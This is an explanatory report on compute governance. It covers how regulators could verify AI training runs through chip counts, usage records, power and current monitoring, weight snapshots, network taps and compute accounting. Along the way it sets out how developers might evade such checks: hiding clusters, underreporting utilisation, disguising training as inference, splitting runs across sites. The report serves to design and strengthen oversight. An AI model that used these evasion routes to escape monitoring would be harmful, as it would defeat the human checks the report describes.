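# Which AI safety practices can be verified and enforced through compute access

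## What oversight of compute can observe, and when a safety practice can be checked by it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Developers of the most advanced AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large data centres and come from a handful of suppliers. A government, or a group of governments bound by a treaty, can monitor how developers use those chips and withhold chips from those who break the rules. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

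It is harder to say how much of AI safety such oversight can cover. A regulator may want developers to register their largest projects, test models before release, protect them from theft, devote enough compute to safety research, and search honestly for faults in their own systems. Some of these practices leave substantial evidence in how chips are used, but others leave almost none.

### Training, inference and weights

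A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, chips set the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. This computation, called a training run, takes weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the resulting weights can run the model or alter it with further training, which usually takes far less compute than the original run.

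Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. A single inference takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total volume is vast. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The paper also estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. A developer might therefore hide a forbidden training run among the legitimate work that keeps its clusters busy day and night, and a stolen or secretly kept model can run on too few chips for overseers to notice.

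### Why chips are easier to oversee than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base the case for compute governance on the physical properties of chips. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can deny others access, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm (the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s). Chips are also quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed. The concentrated supply chain strengthens the case. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

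Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all of these properties, but did not rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any of them. They also gave the finished model a low rating for detectability. Electricity, like compute, takes large installations to supply, but it has so many other uses that a verifier who tried to account for all of it would have to pry into activities unrelated to AI.

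Quantifying a developer's use of compute comes down to one multiplication. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the version that a cloud provider would apply to each customer:

compute used = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Speed here means floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A FLOP is one arithmetical step, and training compute is usually measured in FLOP. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days. That is three times the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act's extra duties begin. An inspector can count the chips and the days, but utilisation is harder to verify because it comes from logs or estimates. A developer who reported 12% instead of 40% would appear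 to have stayed under the threshold.

The formula also separates work done over a period, in FLOP, from capacity at a given moment, in FLOP per second. Rules tend to mix up the two, but a limit on training runs applies to the work done, while a cap on how much hardware somebody may hold or rent applies to capacity.

An observer who can see a data centre may still not know what it is being used for. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, a few may be underground, and a building full of AI chips looks much the same from orbit whether it is training a model or serving customers. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assumes, as a precaution, that they will do so with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

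### What a verifier has to establish

The most developed account of the task comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They start from declarations, the reports in which a developer states what chips it has and what it ran on them. A verifier, which could be a regulator, another state or an international body, then has to establish four things:

- The declarations are accurate: the developer really did the training or inference it describes.
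- The declared work, taken as true, complies with the rules.
- The developer made no undeclared use of chips that the verifier knows about.
- The developer has no hidden chips.

Each of the four statements addresses a different way of cheating. A developer can lie about how it produced a model, or report truthfully and hope that nobody notices a violation, such as forbidden biological data in the training set. It can also run a secret job on a known cluster or build a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues adapted the scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks whether a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. If all four statements hold, no large-scale breach is possible, but in practice each holds only with some probability.

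Some rules need only one of the four checks. A cap on the number of chips a developer may own requires only the search for hidden chips, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips are doing. A rule that a company must serve its customers the model it advertises requires only a check on accuracy. Prohibitions are harder to verify, because showing that something did not happen requires accounting for all the compute that could have been used to do it.

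A design that is strong on one item may be weak on the others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that link a data centre to the outside world. The device records a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, of everything passing in or out. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random, and the developer must reproduce the matching work in a secure facility. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random picks will expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 picks will therefore expose at least one with 96% probability, however much traffic the data centre handles. This checks accuracy very well if the developer can reproduce its work exactly, and it makes it hard to get the results of a secret job out of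 the building. The design leaves judging whether the work was lawful to a later stage, and it does not cover chips in other buildings.

This is why Baker and colleagues hold that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration with 95% probability, a breach in declared work with 90%, undeclared use of a known cluster with 90% and a hidden cluster with 40%. A developer set on cheating will build the hidden cluster, so the verifier's chance of catching the developer is 40%, not the 79% average of the four checks. Catching 99% of false declarations instead of 95% would not change that chance. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden clusters, also with a 40% success rate, would raise it to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

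Baker and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to the rule. A hidden cluster may cost so much that a cheater prefers a cheaper but riskier route. A developer might also commit several breaches that are each too small for the relevant check to detect but add up to a large one. They suggest setting each check to trigger at half the size that counts as a violation, so that an undetected breach in declared work and another in undeclared work will not together exceed the limit.

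Power records alone are a weak check on secret computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much a developer could secretly run on known chips if the verifier had only a record of their power use. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case amount was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, and a schedule built to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Allowing the verifier to do more, such as re-run the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059. Even if inspectors found every hidden facility, a treaty that relied only on power meters in the known ones would leave room for a large amount of secret computation.

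### Evidence, trigger and sanction

These schemes use compute in three ways, and a rule can rely on one without the others. Records of chip use can be evidence of what a developer did, a given amount of compute can trigger a duty, and access to compute is a benefit that a government can withdraw. This division loosely follows the capacities that Sastry and colleagues think compute gives governments: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

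A compute trigger is the easiest kind of rule to verify, because the verifier needs only a quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, so that all compute above it needs checking. The duty that the threshold triggers may have little to do with chips. Under the AI Act, a developer over the threshold must assess and reduce the risks of its model and report serious incidents, and chip records will not show whether it did so carefully. Even the amount of compute may be hard to confirm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that they all relied on figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

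Threatening to withdraw compute can help enforce a rule, but it doesn't show whether a developer has broken it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that verification can connect directly to enforcement because access to chips can be denied. A government can cut off a developer's chips for any violation, including one it learned about from a whistleblower or a leaked memo. A regulator ready to withhold chips over careless safety testing still needs another way to find out that the testing was careless.

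### Four questions for a safety practice

Whether oversight of compute can check a given practice depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can the rule be written as a measurable property of hardware, models, data or code?
2. Does breaking it leave a trace in large-scale compute use?
3. Can an outsider read that trace without trusting the developer?
4. Does passing the check show that the developer did the practice well, or only that it did it?

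Baker and colleagues give reason for some optimism about the wording of rules. They list rules with quite different purposes and show how each might be written as a statement about models, data and code. The table condenses their list. In it, "frontier" models are those trained with large-scale compute.

| Rule | What the verifier would examine |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models regularly for security risks | Models and their outputs, at set intervals of training compute or benchmark performance |
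| Apply safeguards in large-scale deployment | Inputs and outputs, for instance whether filters and oversight checks ran on them |
| Apply safeguards during development | Model design, training data and code |
| Halt work on a model whose risks are unmanageable | Any stronger model with a suspect training history; any new outputs from the risky model |
| Disclose frontier models and their training compute | Training compute, calculated from model design and training data |
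| Share access to a particular model with other countries | Whether the outputs come from that model |
| Share access to one's best model | The same, with a comparison against the developer's other models |
| Restrict models made for military use | Training data, for instance limits on weapons data |
| Meet international norms in mass deployment | Training data for later adjustments, and input filters |

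Baker and colleagues do not claim that the list covers a company's general cybersecurity or its ownership, and they note that small models often suffice for narrow military purposes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, also examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing ways to verify them.

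Other practices are ruled out because they leave too little trace in the use of compute. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, a floor they chose for practical reasons. A hundred gaming cards from a shop equal about 33 H100s in computing power, so a verifier who wanted to track tens of AI chips would have to track gamers as well. With this floor, a verifier can check a requirement on 90% of a frontier model's training data but may not be able to check the same requirement on 100%, because the last few per cent can take very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to bans on research, where verification depends largely on how much computing infrastructure the forbidden experiments need. Skipping a test uses no compute, so the verifier has to demand a record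 that the test took place.

Some coarse facts can be read from a trace without trusting the developer. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took external measurements of the current flowing into a chip and built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work (idling and inference). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which forbidden training ran, including training under five kinds of disguise. This conflicts less with the weak results for power readings than it may seem to, because detecting that some training took place on a chip is a different task from setting an upper limit on all the computation a clever adversary could hide there. The method still depends partly on the developer, since incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine it.

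Checking more detailed facts, such as which model a developer tested and on what data, requires access to information that developers and states keep secret. Cryptography offers a partial solution, which Harack described in Lawfare in 2026. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives the result along with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, offers a version of this in hardware. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic, though Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

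Opinions differ on how soon such tools could satisfy a rival state. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Ansari's survey of twenty hardware mechanisms gives some support to the more cautious estimates, because it found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator needs less from these tools because it can demand records and punish false ones. Chips are also only one source of assurance. The UN board lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware that attests to its own activity and protection for whistleblowers. Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which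 they regard as complementary.

Better hardware helps least with judging the quality of a safety practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements makes this point about evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Even if a verifier could be certain that the right model took the right test on secure chips, the science of evaluations would still be at an early stage, with AI capabilities growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. Looking inside the model does not yet solve this problem, as the UN board considers current techniques inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to another party.

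Compute oversight is better suited to checking whether a developer has registered a large training run than to checking internal red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour in one's own model. A large run occupies thousands of chips for months, and the developer complies fully with the registration rule by correctly reporting a quantity. Red-teaming can take a small team and modest hardware, and a developer that avoids areas where it might find problems may use as much compute as one that searches honestly.

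A rule can do well on all four questions and still miss its purpose, as Baker and colleagues warn about their own framework. A verifier might prove that a developer stayed below a given number of operations, or that a model scored below a given mark on a risk test, without knowing whether the limit or the test protects anyone. Where precise limits are impossible, Baker and colleagues favour conservative ones that are regularly reassessed. Compute thresholds are obvious candidates for reassessment. Sastry and colleagues point out that progress in hardware and algorithms forces regulators to keep moving a threshold, and that some modifications after training that take little compute could greatly change what a model can do. A developer could then comply with a limit on training compute and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

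## Registering large training runs and finding unregistered ones

One of the simplest compute rules a government can make is to require developers to report any training run above a certain size. The European Union has such a rule, California uses a similar threshold to decide which developers have safety duties, and the United States had a federal reporting rule until January 2025. In each case, developers calculate and report their own figures. To verify them, a regulator needs ways to check the reported runs and detect unreported ones.

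### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large run starts, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

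California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used in fine-tuning, to determine which developers of the most advanced models must publish safety documents and report serious incidents. It doesn't create a register of training runs.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to a register. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also set a hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari concludes that it still showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested it on a company with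 something to hide.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, which equals the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Some researchers have proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

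### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute of a run before it starts from the number of parameters (another word for the model's weights) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. They perform about four more to work out how each parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

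The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the speed of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 26 million chip-hours, or 69 days on 16,000 chips. At 30% utilisation, it would take 35 million chip-hours, or 92 days.

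An auditor can check the two estimates against each other, since the first comes from the model's design and data and the second from the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose a developer's records show 26 million H100-hours for a run that it reports as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Those figures imply that the chips ran at less than 10% of their peak speed. A badly managed cluster could be that slow, but the auditor would want an explanation. The comparison only works if at least one of the two sets of records is genuine, which most of the tools below are meant to ensure.

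Ansari rated such tools on a four-level scale in April 2026. "Near-term" tools need engineering work but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" tools are plausible but have no working prototype. No tool in the table is rated "speculative", the lowest level.

| Tool | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Deployable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
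| Workload classifiers | Deployable now with cooperative users, otherwise near-term | No systematic tests against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Labour, and no continuous view |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Little coordination between providers |
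| Registry of chips | Near-term | Secure chip identifiers need more research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Requires R&D | Weak support for jobs that span many chips |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | No protocol that is both efficient and provably secure |

### Billing records and workload classifiers

Cloud providers already record, for billing and fraud detection, which chips a customer rented, for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and bandwidth they used. A regulator could ask providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. Ansari attributes this approach to Egan and Heim. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data, so the customer would lose little confidentiality.

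The number of chip-hours that should trigger a warning depends on utilisation, which an invoice does not show. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation but only 2.8 million at full utilisation. A cautious provider would set the warning at 2.8 million, which would also flag some customers who ran at 40% and performed only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That seems tolerable, because few customers rent chips on this scale and a follow-up question takes little effort.

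A more serious gap is that Google and Meta train models on their own hardware, so no independent provider holds the records. Customers may also spread their work over several providers, and nobody currently adds up their total compute use.

Usage records show how much computing took place but not what kind. Workload classifiers are programs trained to identify the type of job, such as AI training, from measurements such as power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips' cores are. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as records from MIT's Supercloud cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

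Despite this figure, most flags could be false if a provider applied the classifier to every job. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 others, so five flags in six will be false. The provider can avoid most of this problem by ignoring small jobs and investigating the few large ones by hand, since a run above 10²⁵ FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

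Deliberately disguised training is harder to detect. The 95% accuracy figure comes from users who had no reason to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a run is spread across providers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that classifying workloads from power use and similar measurements would be difficult if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive the verifier. They thought temporary access to the developer's code would help, because the verifier could record correctly labelled examples of the developer's real work. Kimpson's more recent monitor gives somewhat more reason for optimism. It detected disguised training from the current flowing into a chip, although it also needs honest recordings of permitted work.

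Power readings for a whole building are much coarser. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training drew an average of 150 kilowatts (about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), which would hardly stand out in a large data centre. A cluster of 16,000 H100s draws around 20 megawatts and is much easier to notice, but a climate simulation of the same size could look similar on the meter. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

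A verifier can also try to make large training runs impractical on certain chips, which removes the need to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users, which are small, but not the large updates that chips exchange during a distributed training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, training methods that need less communication are improving, and Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of those models are about a fortieth the size of the 405-billion-parameter example, so the limits would still obstruct the largest runs. No published analysis shows how slow the outside connections would have to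 be.

### Reconstructing a run from its weights

Classifiers and meters look at a run from the outside. Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to reconstruct what actually happened on a chip, using the changing weights as a record. A model's weights at any moment are the almost exact result of everything that training has done to them so far. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on the chip (its firmware) pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. The timing has to be random, or a developer could put false weights in place beforehand.
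2. The chip records a hash of the copy, and the developer stores the copy itself.
3. For each run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals.
4. An inspector reads the hashes from a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript that explains each one.
5. The verifier picks a few segments of the transcript and repeats them, starting from one stored set of weights and checking whether the training data leads to the next.
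6. If the segments match, the verifier examines the transcript for compliance with the rules, including the total compute of the run.

A chip's share of the weights consists of millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs will not produce the same share by chance. But the verifier has to allow small differences when repeating a segment, because hardware noise makes the weights of identical runs diverge. Repeating a few segments takes far less compute than repeating every run in full, which would double the compute used for training worldwide.

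The method builds on proof of learning, which researchers devised to settle disputes over who trained a model. Regulators face a harder problem because a developer hiding a run knows exactly how the model was trained, unlike someone who falsely claims to have trained it. A state might also be willing to spend more on forging a convincing transcript than the original run cost. Other researchers have already beaten early versions of proof of learning, and Shavit left the design of a secure protocol for regulators as an open problem.

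Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The developer could have its chips record a hash of its data and settings before the run, which would commit it to them before it can know which weights the snapshots will capture. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The rules could also require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate, which would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. This requirement fits current practice poorly, because developers often continue training from an earlier model. A workable register would have to link each run to the model it started from and include that model's training compute in the total, as the cumulative thresholds in European and Californian law already imply.

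The transcripts contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer first hands over only hashes of them, then supplies the files themselves inside a small cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The verifier learns whether the checks succeeded but does not see the data. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. A national regulator should find it easier to set up, because it can license an auditor and prosecute leaks.

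Compliance also creates ongoing overhead for developers. A stored copy of a large model's weights can take up terabytes, and the developer must keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because a snapshot alone does not show the size of the run it came from. Shavit expects that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, but does not give a measured figure for the overhead.

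The firmware also has no simple way to distinguish jobs that involve a model's weights from the weather models and other scientific work that AI chips run. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that a developer allows the verifier to monitor. Companies could start voluntarily by publishing hashes of the transcripts of their large runs. This would help prove what they trained, but it would not show that they trained nothing else.

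A counter on the chip would be more direct. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, which engineers could adapt for regulators at low cost. But they were built for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Stronger designs would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure or spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have such features. A counter would measure only how much a chip had computed, so an inspector would still have to find out which chips had worked on the same model.

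### How many chips to inspect

Nobody could examine every AI chip, but a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them and an inspector needs to find only one. Shavit calculates the sample size. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot:

*q* = *H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*))

Here *H* is the compute of the part of the run that counts as a violation, *a* is the number of operations a chip can perform per day, *T* is the length of the monitoring period in days, *C* is the number of chips the developer owns, and *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The second is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot. To catch the run with probability *p*, the inspector must examine at least

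*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

chips per period. (This is the simple case in which the violation lasts exactly one monitoring period. Stretching a run over a longer time would let the developer use fewer chips, but the inspector would sample them repeatedly, so the developer would gain less than 5%.)

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spends 10²⁵ FLOP on an unregistered run over 30 days, all after it should have reported the run. At full speed, the run needs about 3,860 chips, or 3.9% of the fleet. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. The chance that a randomly chosen chip in the fleet holds such a snapshot, *q*, is therefore about 3.7%. An inspector who examines 20 chips that month has a 53% chance of catching the run. Examining 62 chips raises this to 90%, and 100 chips to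 98%.

The calculation cautiously assumes that chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy about 9,600 chips, and 24 inspections would give the same 90%. But Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because snapshots taken before a run crosses the threshold don't prove a violation, as the developer might have stopped there. To make the guarantee apply at 10²⁵ itself, a regulator would have to set *H* at half that amount and double the inspections to about 125 a month.

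Catching a larger run takes far fewer inspections. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days.

| Compute of the run | Inspections a year, fleet of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, fleet of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | not applicable | 58 |

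An international body would need to use the last column because it would have to treat all owners' chips as one fleet. If several companies or states each contributed a small share of their chips to a joint run, separate audits of each owner could easily miss it. Shavit estimates that finding runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the nuclear agency had in 2021.

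Inspectors would confirm that each chip's serial number matches the one requested, collect the hashes, and look for signs of tampering. They could work on site, or developers could remove the storage drives from the servers and ship the servers to a neutral location. Physical examination matters because an owner with unlimited access can eventually defeat a chip's electronic protections, but usually has to damage the chip visibly to do it.

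Random sampling works only if the inspector has a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of every chip from the factory onwards, and would hold the last known owner responsible for any missing chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips. Scher and Thiergart also prefer following chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can train a model across many small sites. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments may be unable to find. An unregistered run small enough to use only those chips could escape the whole system.

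As of late 2026, inspectors could visit a data centre and count its chips, but they could not carry out the inspections in the table because the chips would hold no snapshots to collect.

### Accounting for all chip time

An unregistered run may also show up as a gap in a developer's records of chip use. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of everything its chips did, a verifier tests the entries, and the two work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

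How precisely a developer must account for its chip time depends on the size of its fleet and how long a hidden run could last. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 116,000 of them. To rule out such a run within one month, the developer has to account for more than 96% of its chip time. If the run could continue for a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.3%, or below 0.03% for a fleet of a million chips. California's threshold is ten times higher, so it allows ten times the unexplained share.

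Power records are not this precise, even when a verifier re-runs declared work. Kimpson and colleagues left 5.9% of declared capacity unaccounted for. If the same share of the fleet of 100,000 H100s were unaccounted for, it would leave room for an undeclared run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP every month. A run of that size would be large enough to break the EU's reporting rule, but one above 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six months.

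Baker and colleagues use power meters and other analog sensors for a more limited purpose, to estimate how much computing took place in total. A separate, physically secured cluster re-runs parts of the declared work to confirm that it happened and how much it contributed to that total. The sensors reveal little, and engineers could add them to existing data centres. However, it is hard to predict how much power a given workload should use on a given cluster, and how efficiently the cluster could have run it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with developing tests to detect declared work designed to deceive the re-running.

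Network taps collect much richer evidence. A tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it, and engineers can add taps to existing data centres at different levels of the network, as Naci Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Cankaya also led the work on fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The most complete plan for using those fingerprints is Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that invites criticism from engineers.

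Under this plan, the verifier receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the original data and a manifest that lists what each stretch of traffic contained, such as a reply to a particular request. The checking takes place in an isolated room inside the developer's data centre. At least three independently built computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the challenged work and compare results. Nothing leaves the room unless the results match, and by default the verifier learns only that the challenged records passed.

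The design currently suits inference better than training. A tapped group of chips can be as small as a few hundred if they are serving users, because little data has to cross the group's boundary. Chips in a training run exchange far more data, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around a whole cluster or tap the cluster's much faster internal connections, probably by sampling them at random. In a reply to a reader, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

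Reproducing the whole output of a group of chips can help a verifier find unregistered runs, because a secretly trained model would have no obvious way to leave the group. The verifier can also compare the number of tokens the chips produced with the number they could have produced in that time. A large shortfall would suggest that the chips were also doing something else.

A verifier can check work by re-running it only if the same calculation gives the same result. Cankaya finds that inference can be repeated this way if the developer records details such as the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together. One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would force developers to freeze or rebuild much of their software. The reader later withdrew the objection for inference but maintained it for training,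 where each step depends on all the steps before it. Storing copies of the weights during training reduces this difficulty because a verifier can start from the nearest copy, as in Shavit's scheme. But the copies require more storage, and small numerical differences can still accumulate between them.

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Many of the parts already exist. For example, Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic. But exchanges don't have to worry that a foreign government built their taps, and nobody has yet tested the complete system against attacks by foreign governments.

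The prototypes of 2026 cover individual parts of the system:

- Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has compared ways of tapping the cables in AI data centres for reliability and delay. It is studying whether passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, still work at the speeds of the newest connections. The answer will largely decide whether taps can monitor the internal traffic of a training run.
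- Amodo has also begun experiments on memory wiping, which fills a machine's memory with random data and then checks that the data is there, leaving no space for a hidden job. Cankaya describes this work as early-stage and gives no measured detection rates.
- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model. It reads a record of power use, temperature, memory and chip activity and judges whether the chips were training or serving a model, and how large the model was.
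- Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, for language models with 13 billion parameters. One proof covering 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single A100.

The proofs are slow, but a verifier needs to check only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000 chips. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were non-compliant. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips. The calculation concerns inference, though, and extrapolates from one measured result. Cankaya later called the draft outdated because such proofs would be practical sooner than predicted, which could make the isolated rooms unnecessary.

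The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, describes it as a small group of engineers. A May 2026 meeting on the same methods drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

False alarms could undermine even a well-built system. A mismatched hash may come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software, and the verifier can't tell which from the hash alone. Cankaya warns that a treaty would collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but would stop deterring anyone if developers could always blame a malfunction. Several readers thought the draft underestimated this danger, especially where AI inspectors have to judge what a model was used for. A reporting rule is less vulnerable to false alarms because the verifier has to establish only a quantity, not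 anyone's intentions. The verifier can also repeat a failed check, since a random fault is unlikely to occur in the same place twice.

### When training looks like use

Many of these checks rely on the difference between training a model and running it. Reinforcement learning, now a major part of how developers train advanced models, makes that difference harder to see. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem or fixing a program. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts means running the model (inference), which can take most of the compute.

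Whether the attempts are counted can determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the most useful quarter. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts use 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on 2.5 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter, adds 6.1 × 10²⁴. Together they exceed the EU threshold, though neither does alone. A developer who reported only the compute used to adjust the weights would leave out more than half of the total. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning in its total, and the AI Act's recitals include activities meant to improve a model before release, which seem to cover the attempts.

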